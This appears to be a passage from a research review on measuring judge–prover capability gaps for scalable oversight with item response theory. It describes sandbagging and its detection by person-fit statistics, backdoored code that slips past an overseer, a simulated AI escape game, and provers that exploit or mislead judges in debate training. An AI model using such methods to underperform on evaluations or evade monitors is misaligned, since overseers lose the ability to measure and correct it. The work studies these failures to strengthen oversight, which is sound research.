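*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) looks for separate abilities within what seems to be a single skill. It uses ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions about planning problems, where actions must turn a starting state into a goal. Eleven open models from three families answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or, in most cases, with files for recording their search.

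A non-compensatory model with two abilities fitted best by two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. It also predicted held-out answers more accurately than a one-ability model (86.1% against 84.7%). Huang and colleagues call one ability operational reasoning, which covers what actions are possible now and what they would change. The other is structural enumeration, which covers what can be reached at all and what every successful plan must pass through.

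An additive model with two abilities barely improved on a model with one, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the abilities can't substitute for each other. But their additive formula gives every item the same weights, so only the sum of the abilities matters, and that sum is a single ability. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out the usual formula, P = σ(a·θ − b), in which the weights a vary between items.

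There is stronger evidence that the abilities respond differently to training and help. Operational reasoning rose with model size and with step-by-step reasoning, while structural enumeration stayed nearly flat. Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable states. Its accuracy on one structural task rose from 57% to 70%, and its estimated structural ability rose, while its estimated operational ability did not clearly change. When it had to write a program to produce such a list itself, its accuracy on the task fell to 35%.

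If the pattern holds, the capability gap between a small judge and a larger prover from the same model family will be wide on questions about the next action and almost zero on questions about what can be reached. However, the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters and all the questions came from one benchmark, so frontier models may behave differently.

Accuracy also depends on the answer format. On the hardest structural task, models were right about 3% of the time when they had to produce an answer and 63% of the time when they judged whether a statement was true. Guessing would explain much of the second figure, but the gap is another reason not to estimate a judge's ability from how well it solves problems.

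### A map of models and items

Multidimensional IRT requires the analyst to decide how many abilities to include. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places language models and items on a map. The chance of success falls with the distance between them:

log-odds = θ + β − distance

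In this formula, θ is the language model's overall performance and β is how easy the item is. Suppose a judge and a prover have the same θ, and an item lies 0.5 units from the judge and 2.5 from the prover. The judge's log-odds on that item are two logits higher than the prover's. Another item could give the prover the same advantage. As with the axes above, rotating the map has no effect, so only the distances on it matter.

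Luo and colleagues fitted the map to answers from 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH items. A fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239. The totals differ by 14, but Phi alone was right on 1,086 items and DeepSeek alone on 1,072.

Two models could disagree that much by chance even if a single ability explained their scores. If each got a random 56% of the items right, they would disagree on about 2,830. The patterns in the disagreements are better evidence against a single ability. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles, BgGPT got all 122 items right where the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 where it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% make them look nearly equal at logic, but BgGPT was probably answering "Yes" every time and Hebrew-Gemma "No".

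Items with the same correct answer tended to be close together on the map, and more so when evaluators scored an option's letter instead of its text. Part of the map therefore reflects answering habits rather than skill. Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do better on items with a particular correct answer. Removing this tendency's estimated contribution from the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

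Removing a habit statistically may not give the same result as testing without it. In a separate experiment with 17 models, rankings based on option letters had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings based on the text of unlabelled options, but the correlation fell to 0.88 after the adjustment for letters. An experimenter who suspects such a habit should retest the models in the format of the debate. Habits also don't explain the whole map. In a group of 100 models, distances improved predictions of held-back answers even after the researchers allowed for each model's performance on every combination of task and correct answer.

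### Dimensions of safety behavior

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies these methods to how models behave when they receive harmful, harmless or misleading requests. Its eight benchmarks contain 5,255 items, and the researchers kept the 5,067 on which the 192 language models differed. Here, "ability" means a model's tendency to respond in the way the benchmark rewards, whether or not that response is desirable.

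The researchers fitted a 2PL model to each benchmark separately, so each language model had eight abilities. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests; OR-Bench-Hard, at the opposite end, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful |
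| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm. The factor names summarize which benchmarks go together and may not describe what the factors are. Do-Not-Answer, for example, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it is grouped under truthfulness.

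The 77% refers to differences between the models' eight abilities, not to their individual answers. CFI and one form of parallel analysis supported three factors, another form supported two, and RMSEA never indicated a close fit. The researchers then fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the items. A second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little. The only conclusion they consider robust is that there are at least two dimensions.

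Averaging negatively correlated benchmarks hides differences between models. Models' ability scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, and both were negatively correlated with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. When the researchers averaged the three scores, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three measured strictness, the correlation was 0.96.

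Measuring the dimensions separately need not take many test items. Three fixed tests of 25 items each reproduced the rankings on the three factors with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. For several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to reproduce the ranking with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

#### Matched models that disagree

The 134 models form 8,911 pairs. A 40-item test could distinguish the two models on at least one benchmark in all but 41 pairs. These 41 pairs were matched on all eight abilities as closely as such a test can show, yet half of them disagreed on at least 1,052 items. The smallest number of disagreements in any pair was 284.

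Some of these disagreements are noise. When the researchers sent the same questions to the same model again, the median rate of changed marks was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer but 25% on TruthfulQA, where the automatic grader was sensitive to small changes in wording. At that rate, TruthfulQA alone could account for about 200 of the 1,052 disagreements. Under item response theory, equally able models should also disagree sometimes. If both had an 88% chance of success on every item, they would disagree on about 21% of them, roughly the share in the matched pairs. The result is therefore consistent with the statistical model being correct, but it shows that two judges with the same abilities can still fail on very different questions.

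The researchers used the disagreements to recognize models, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models behind commercial access points from their answers to 500 selected items. An experimenter could use this method to check that a company has not replaced the judge or prover since the ability test.

### Person fit

An item response model predicts which items an AI model should get right, as well as how many. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable the AI model's actual pattern of right and wrong answers is. Suppose an AI model of a given ability has chances of 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5% of getting each of five items right. The probability that it gets only the three easiest right is about 0.37. Getting only the three hardest right gives the same total score, but the probability is about 0.00001.

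The usual statistic, l_z, compares the log-likelihood of the observed answers, ℓ, with its expected value at the estimated ability:

l_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ

A very negative value means the AI model failed too many items that should have been easy for it and passed too many that should have been hard. In human testing, this can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests whether person fit can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its performance because it is being evaluated. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models applied the instruction to every item, others only to their weakest category of harm, and others only when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction made the models look safer, whereas a prover hiding its capabilities would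 look weaker, but the statistical problem is the same.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, person fit detected 90% of the runs in which caution was limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Selective changes produce improbable combinations of answers, but a uniform change makes the model look like an ordinary one with a different ability. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) also miss differences that make every item harder for one family by the same amount.

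Detecting a uniform change requires an earlier measurement. Comparing the model's ability on 40 items with its previous ability detected 84% of the uniform runs. Both checks together detected 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. There were only about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following a prompt. A model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch.

A prover that underperforms uniformly on the ability test will make the capability gap look smaller than it is, and the pattern of its answers may not reveal this. A model can also get a poor person-fit score without deliberately underperforming. For example, a specialist model may fail easy items outside its field and pass hard ones within it, which makes a single ability score misleading.

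### When judge and prover make the same mistakes

A judge can correct a prover only on questions where it knows better or can recognize a good objection. Two pairs of models with the same gap may differ in how often this happens. Suppose that on 100 equally hard questions the prover gets 80 right alone and the judge gets 60, a gap of 0.98 logits:

| Overlap of mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Only the judge right | Error consistency |
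|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| As expected by chance | 48 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Below chance | 45 | 5 | 15 | −0.14 |

The gap is the same in every row. With complete overlap, the judge shares all 20 of the prover's mistakes and cannot correct any from its own knowledge. In the last row, it has the right answer in 15 of those 20 cases.

Error consistency is the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

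k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 82% for two models that are each 90% accurate, but 50% for two that are each 50% accurate, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more similar than they are.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which also takes account of which answers the models chose and how confident they were. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds the products. Two models that both give 80% to one option and 20% to another have an agreement of 0.68. CAPA calculates the expected agreement as if each model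 spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, then puts the observed and expected agreement into the formula for k.

Neither measure accounts for how difficult each item is. Suppose a judge with an ability of 0 and a prover with an ability of 1 take a test on which half the items have a difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3. Under the Rasch model, their error consistency would be about 0.78 even if they shared no quirks, because both pass most of the easy items and fail most of the hard ones. An experimenter can correct for this by setting the expected agreement on each item to the value the item response model predicts.

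#### Effects on judging and training

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-form answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They calculated similarity from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges accepted more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and acceptance. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions.

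Shared mistakes could produce this result even if the judge has no preference for familiar writing, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the prover will accept it. The judge's total score on an ability test won't, alone, reveal either problem.

Similarity also affected weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between the pair's similarity and the strong model's improvement. Much of this correlation came from the pair's difference in accuracy. Controlling for that difference reduced the correlation to −0.35, so at a given accuracy gap the strong model still tended to gain more from a supervisor that made different mistakes.

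A weak supervisor can know things that the strong model does not. The weak supervisor correctly answered some questions that a copy of the strong model, trained on correct answers, got wrong. The strong model trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% of these correctly. The performance of the copy trained on correct answers is the usual ceiling for performance gap recovered (PGR), so learning what the supervisor knows is one way a model trained on weak labels can exceed that ceiling.

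Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, a judge and prover near the frontier will share more mistakes than a weaker pair with the same capability gap. The tests were all multiple-choice and did not include debate. The researchers also could not vary similarity while holding capability fixed, so they could not show that similarity caused the effects on judging or training.

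## How oversight success changes with the measured gap

If oversight fails more often as the capability gap widens, researchers should be able to plot success against the gap and see how wide a gap a protocol can handle. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt so far in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had about fifteen language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch, judge or contain another model, and related the results to the models' general ability. Most later studies of debate compare a few judges without placing judge and prover on a common scale.

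### Elo ratings as abilities

Elo ratings come from chess, where they express each player's strength as a single number. In the oversight games, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating and that of the model it oversees:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(overseen) − E(overseer)) / 400))

The Elo model is the Rasch model in other units. The overseer corresponds to the test-taker and its opponent to the item, so a stronger opponent is a harder item. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.30, so 400 points equal 2.30 logits, and one logit is about 174 points.

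| Overseer's lead in Elo points | Lead in logits | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | −2.30 | 9% |
| −200 | −1.15 | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

Elo ratings also share the Rasch model's assumptions. The formula has no discrimination parameter, so it assumes that a given rating lead has the same effect against every opponent. It has no floor for guessing either, which is a problem in debate.

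Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the overseen model. A model rated 1,000 as overseer and 900 as the overseen model would win 64% of the time when overseeing a copy of itself. As with Rasch abilities, only differences between ratings are meaningful. To separate the two roles, the researchers played every overseer against every opponent.

### From general ability to skill at a game

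Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A general gap of 400 points means that, ties aside, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, not that the stronger model has ten times the odds of solving a problem.

They then assumed that skill at a game, E, depends on general ability, g, in three stages:

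E(g) = E₁, if g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

E(g) = E₂, if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play at all, and small gains in general ability don't help. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can. For example, two superhuman players will always draw at tic-tac-toe, however far apart they are in general ability. The same gap in general ability can therefore produce a large skill gap in one game and none in another. The full curve is a straight-line conversion, like those used to link two tests, with a flat stretch added at each end.

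To check this shape, Engels and colleagues used a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs that played the game against one another. Game ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the perfect strategy. Some weaker models strayed from this pattern, and the researchers suggest that this may be because Arena ratings partly reflect what people like rather than intelligence.

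### Results from four games

The researchers did not see all three stages in every oversight game, so they used a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters to choose between a straight line and one that levels off. The table shows how each role's rating changed with general ability. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 Arena points stronger than its overseer, assuming the best number of intermediate steps.

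| Game | Overseer's job | Rating as the overseen | Rating as overseer | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behavior in a program | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its developer | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

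Guessing alone would give a score of 50% in Debate, whereas random players almost never win the other games, so Debate's much higher percentage is not directly comparable with theirs. A judge who knew the answer to 3.4% of the questions and guessed the rest would match Debate's estimated 51.7%. The estimate therefore implies that the judge would learn almost nothing from the debate at this gap.

The debate results in the table are for TruthfulQA questions. The researchers found similar slopes on a reading task and a logic task, but on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, ratings were mostly flat in both roles. The effect of general ability on judging therefore varied by task, even within the debate protocol.

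The steep line in Backdoor Code reflects programming skill more than deception, which makes it less worrying than it first appears. To win, a model had to write a program that worked normally, misbehaved in one case and got past the overseer. Stronger models met the first two conditions more often, but among programs that met both, the overseer was no more likely to miss a strong model's backdoor than a weak one's. The line should therefore flatten once models nearly always produce working programs.

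In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times. Stronger models did not escape more often, even after the researchers changed the rules to encourage this. The models used much the same strategies, which may explain the result. It may also depend on the narrator, since the same model decided every game.

From these differences, Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should give the overseer an advantage at equal general ability, and that general ability should help the overseer more than its opponent. By their figures, Debate and Wargames meet the second condition, but neither had a high success rate at a gap of 400.

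### Oversight in several steps

A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They divide the general gap into n equal steps and assume every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The calculation needs two gaps. The general gap, G, is the difference in Arena ratings between the first overseer and the final model. The task gap, D, is the final model's rating in the game minus the first overseer's. If one point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, the chance that all n steps succeed is:

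P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))^(−n)

Suppose G is 400 and D is 0. The final model is 400 points stronger than the overseer in general, but the game favors the overseer enough to make them evenly matched. Against a model of equal general ability, the overseer would lead by 400 points. With two steps, each overseer faces a model only 200 general points stronger, so it leads by 200 points and wins 76% of the time. Both steps succeed 58% of the time.

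| Steps | General gap at each step | Overseer's lead in the game | Success at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Each extra step makes the individual games easier but adds another chance to fail. Here two steps work best, but only by eight points over one step.

The benefit of extra steps disappears if the game gives the overseer no advantage at equal general ability. D is then also 400. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed about 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best here. When the game strongly favors the overseer, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10) / 400, which is the general gap in logits. That is about 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and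 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

Their fitted games lie between these extremes. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap because overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range, the overseen model has the advantage because it gains more from general ability, and one step becomes best again.

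Oversight would also have to succeed many times, so Engels and colleagues extend the calculation to repeated use. If a single failure were permanent and each use had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of avoiding failure would drop to half after about 69 uses.

### How far to trust these estimates

The models that Engels and colleagues listed had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points. The success rates in the last column are for a gap of 400 points, so they come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers assumed that these lines would continue without levelling off, although their three-stage model predicts that they eventually will. The estimates would be too high if overseers reached their limit first, and too low if the overseen models did. The lines are also fitted to few models, several of them from the same families, Gemini and Llama.

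Using Chatbot Arena ratings as the general scale adds another uncertainty, because people vote for answers they like, and a model can gain votes through style without becoming better at finding errors. Engels and colleagues consider the ratings an imperfect but reasonable proxy. If developers tune recent models more closely to voters' tastes, the Arena gap between an old overseer and a new opponent will overstate the difference in the skills that matter for oversight.

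The line for debaters can be flat because the game gives each model a single rating for arguing both the true and the false answer. When a model gets better at arguing, its honest and dishonest sides both improve, and the two effects can cancel out, as Engels and colleagues expected from the adversarial design. The flat line is useful evidence that stronger debaters do not automatically mislead a judge. It does not show what happens when a strong model argues only for a false answer, or when two debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, a case the study excluded.

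The product formula also treats steps as independent. In the two-step example, if both overseers failed in the same situations, the overall success rate would be 76% rather than 58%. If they never failed in the same situation, it would be about 52%. Engels and colleagues concede that they tested only single steps and that dependence between steps could increase or reduce errors. An overseer's win in one game also doesn't make the overseen model trustworthy enough to oversee the next model.

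They also acknowledge that they prompted models to act against the overseer instead of training them to, which may understate what a determined adversary could do. Their programs were simpler than real software, and a simulated escape differs from a real one. These limitations make the percentages poor forecasts. They affect the method less, since anyone could repeat it with a broader set of models, a better general scale and a more realistic game.

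### Judges with equal scores and different results

In two of the newer studies, judges who scored the same alone responded differently to the same provers. If the capability gap determined how much debate helps, they should have responded similarly.

Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each of 100 questions had a true and a false statement, and each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Among the language-model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally accurate before the debates, at 84.8% and 85.3%. After the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9% (p = 0.068). The fall could be due to chance, but the capability gap doesn't easily explain the contrast,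 because it was nearly the same for both judges on these questions.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the other case. Two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered hard multiple-choice questions on which two stronger models disagreed. On 101 science questions from GPQA, both judges scored 22.8% alone. After debates between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma 46.8%. The explanation is probably simpler here. GPQA questions have four options, so both judges were at chance before the debate and may still have differed considerably in how well they could follow an argument.

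#### People against models

Carro and colleagues also recruited 507 people across five experiments, and each person judged one session. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several people's answers were combined by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028).

The groups' different starting points complicate the comparison. The debate group began below 50%, so some of its improvement could come from people dropping a false belief and then guessing. The consultancy group began near 50% and had no room for that kind of gain. The percentages are also consistent with a group of 92 people, and at that size the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence that debate corrected people's beliefs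 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them reliable judges. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% on a later question about a claim related to the debated one was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues estimate, using leaderboards for the models, that the gap was largest for the non-expert people and the small open models, and smallest for the proprietary models. Across more than 75,000 verdicts, people improved with debate, while model judges gained little in most settings and sometimes got worse. If this ordering is right, the size of the gap does not explain who benefited. But nobody has placed the people and models on one scale, and the people started with much lower accuracy than the best models, so they had more room to improve.

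### When the models settle it themselves

Jiang and colleagues designed disagreement resolution, a protocol meant to be easier for a weak judge than debate. The two models look for the point that causes their disagreement and may adopt each other's answers, whereas in a debate each must defend its first answer to the end. After at most five turns, the judge reads the exchange and decides. The researchers kept only the roughly 620 questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first.

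Averaged over three sets of questions, two judges and two pairs of provers, the results were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger prover in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but a judge who always followed the stronger prover would have done slightly better than either. The protocol also leaves the judge little to decide, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases and almost never caught the error when that answer was wrong.

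This explains why the judge's ability mattered less than it does in debate. It also limits what the result can contribute to oversight, because the researchers assume that the provers mostly follow instructions and reason honestly. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. The researchers ranked the judges by their scores alone and used only one pair of provers, so the order of the groups is informative but the distance between them is not.

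Filtering the questions also distorts the measured gap. Since exactly one prover was right on each question, the two provers' accuracies had to add up to 100%. Two models that each score 90% on an ordinary test would still average 50% on the questions where only one of them was right. So the difference between a prover's 64.6% and a judge's 19.6% on such questions can't be used to estimate the gap in general.

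#### A weak majority

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied another arrangement in which models influence one another before the final answer. Two copies of a weak model and one stronger model took turns for four rounds, then decided by majority vote. The two weak copies could outvote the strong model, so even without a separate judge, the arrangement raises a similar question about whether the weaker side recognizes a better answer.

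Xu and colleagues tested ten pairs of weak and strong models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On average, the weak models scored 41.3% alone and the strong ones 62.3%, a gap of about 0.86 logits if we convert the averages directly. With the same models and questions, the group scored 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. When the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won, the strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time if it spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last.

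The strong model lost less influence by speaking last when the accuracy gap was wider, but the loss of accuracy did not vary significantly with the gap. A model can therefore have more influence over a weaker one without a matching improvement in the group's answers.

They also found that giving the strong model more influence did not always improve the group's accuracy. Telling it to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Telling the weak models to be more agreeable as well raised the strong model's influence further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weak models were apparently right often enough for their resistance to be useful. This is consistent with the group being more accurate than the strong model alone, though some of that gain may come from the extra rounds of reasoning.

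### A gap that grows during training

In the 2026 debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues, unlike in the others, the prover became stronger while the judge stayed the same. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems by itself. The prover started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

| Training method | Peak accuracy | Gap to the judge in logits |
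|---|---|---|
| Judge alone supplies the reward | 72.6% | 0.28 |
| Judge hears a critic first | 74.7% | 0.39 |
| Answer key supplies the reward | 77.3% | 0.53 |

These gaps, converted directly from the accuracies, are probably too small. Debate recovered 45% of the difference between ordinary training and training with an answer key, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider this gain less important than the fact that accuracy did not soon fall again.

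Training without a critic began to go wrong when the model led the judge by only about 0.3 logits in solving. That small lead was probably enough only because the model had many attempts at finding the judge's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues found that debate still helped on puzzles with a solving gap of 2.46 logits, but they did not train the prover against the judge. How much a prover has practiced against its judge may therefore matter as much as its lead.

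An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but Kenton and colleagues were able to offset this by adding a debate round in which the model answered its critic. They also prompted the model to behave badly while a weaker judge supplied the reward. Training without a critic led to exploitation very quickly, but debate did not. These comparisons show that changing the judge matters, but the researchers did not work out how success varies over a range of measured gaps.

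The debate also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, although they may have kept critics from explaining real errors clearly. Kenton and colleagues believe that without such restrictions, critics will probably learn to exploit the judge. They contrast their findings with those of Wells and others (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics and saw accuracy rise while critics misled the judge with false objections.

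Even with a fixed judge, this design does not isolate the effect of the gap, because training made the model better at mathematics and also gave it more practice against this particular judge. A model that reached the same accuracy by learning from an answer key might be no better at exploiting the judge than an untrained one.

### Is there a common pattern?

The studies differ in whether they measured a gap at all:

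| Study | What the researchers varied | Measure of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | Overseer and overseen model, in many combinations | Difference in Arena ratings, with separate ratings for each role in each game |
| Carro and colleagues | Type of judge | Leaderboard rank only; also each judge's accuracy before the debate |
| Jiang and colleagues | Judge, provers and protocol | Accuracy alone, but only on questions where the provers disagreed |
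| Kenton and colleagues | Protocol and judge, with a prover that improved in training | None on an ability scale; accuracy alone on the same problems allows a rough estimate |
| Xu and colleagues | Pair of models and speaking order | Difference in accuracy alone |

Only Engels and colleagues used the gap to predict success across a range of gaps, and Xu and colleagues were the only others to test its effect statistically. The remaining studies mainly show what happens when researchers change the judge or the protocol. None of the studies estimated item difficulties and abilities together, so we don't know how a gap in one compares with a gap in another. Even the two that expressed the gap as a number measured it differently, one by votes for preferred answers and the other by correct answers.

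The most consistent finding is that stronger judges tend to give better verdicts. In Engels and colleagues' games, stronger models generally made better overseers, though the effect was weak in Backdoor Code. Weaker judges failed sooner in debate training, and stronger ones benefited more from debate than from disagreement resolution. Exceptions include the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and the judges who almost always accepted what the provers agreed on.

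No similar pattern holds for stronger provers. Greater general ability helped the overseen model in Mafia and Backdoor Code but hardly changed its results in Debate and Wargames. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. The benefit of debate over other protocols doesn't rise or fall steadily with the gap either, as the critic-judge comparisons by Elasky and colleagues suggested.

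An experimenter can widen the gap by the same amount by choosing a stronger debater or a weaker judge, but the two changes can affect oversight differently. On the fitted lines for debate, choosing a debater that is 200 Arena points stronger leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, while choosing a judge that is 200 points weaker lowers it. A curve of success against the gap alone would predict the same result for both, so an experiment also needs to record the judge's own level.

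## Designing an experiment with matched gaps

Experiments with the same capability gap can still differ a great deal. Suppose the prover is 1.33 logits ahead of the judge, and compare three tests, each made of equally hard items:

| Items | Judge alone | Prover alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 62% |
| Medium | 60% | 85% |
| Easy | 90% | 97% |

The prover is often wrong on the hard items, and the judge hardly needs help on the easy ones. An experimenter who matched only the gap could end up comparing hard mathematics with easy reading and mistake an effect of difficulty for an effect of domain.

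### Three distances

On a single scale, the judge and the prover are each some distance from the item as well as from each other:

J = θ(judge) − b

R = θ(prover) − b

G = θ(prover) − θ(judge) = R − J

Any two of these determine the third, so an experimenter can choose only two of them freely. Every change to the experiment alters two at once:

| Change | Judge's distance, J | Prover's distance, R | Gap, G |
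|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Rises | Same | Narrows |
| Stronger prover | Same | Rises | Widens |
| Harder items | Falls | Falls | Same |

If a stronger judge gives better verdicts, the reason may be the narrower gap or simply that the judge finds the items easier. When Elasky and colleagues replaced a Qwen3.5-35B judge with a copy of the prover, they closed the gap in solving ability but also raised the judge's solve rate from 65% to 74%.

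An experiment needs at least two judges and two provers to separate the two explanations. Suppose the judges have abilities of 0 and 1, the provers have abilities of 2 and 3, and the items have a difficulty of 0. The weaker judge and weaker prover have a gap of 2, and so do the stronger judge and stronger prover. If debate helps these pairs by different amounts, the gap alone doesn't determine the benefit. The experimenter can then give the stronger pair items of difficulty 1, which makes the distances between judge, prover and items the same for both pairs. Any remaining difference must come from something else, such as how well a judge copes with long transcripts.

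### A procedure in six steps

1. Calibrate the items on many models outside the experiment. If the judge's own answers help to set the difficulties, an item will look harder because that judge failed it, which matters most when only a dozen models are available. For judging, the item is a proposed solution, so the experimenter also needs right and wrong solutions with difficulties of their own. Difficulty labels from the people who wrote the questions are a poor substitute for calibration. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimated difficulties from the answers of 22 models. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, these had only a weak relationship with the writers' labels, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary from the US standards agency that published the work.

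2. Estimate the solving and judging abilities of every candidate model, with the prompts and settings that it will have in the debate. The most informative items change drastically with ability, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows for one benchmark, so judge and prover need different ones. An adaptive test can stop once the standard error falls below a preset limit, a rule that *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes. Using the same limit in both domains makes the two gaps equally precise. A simpler option is one fixed set of items for all the candidates. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) builds such a set by repeatedly adding the item that most reduces the models' combined standard errors. With either method, the experimenter should compare abilities and not pass rates, because the pass rate on items chosen for information need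 not resemble the pass rate on the full benchmark, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out.

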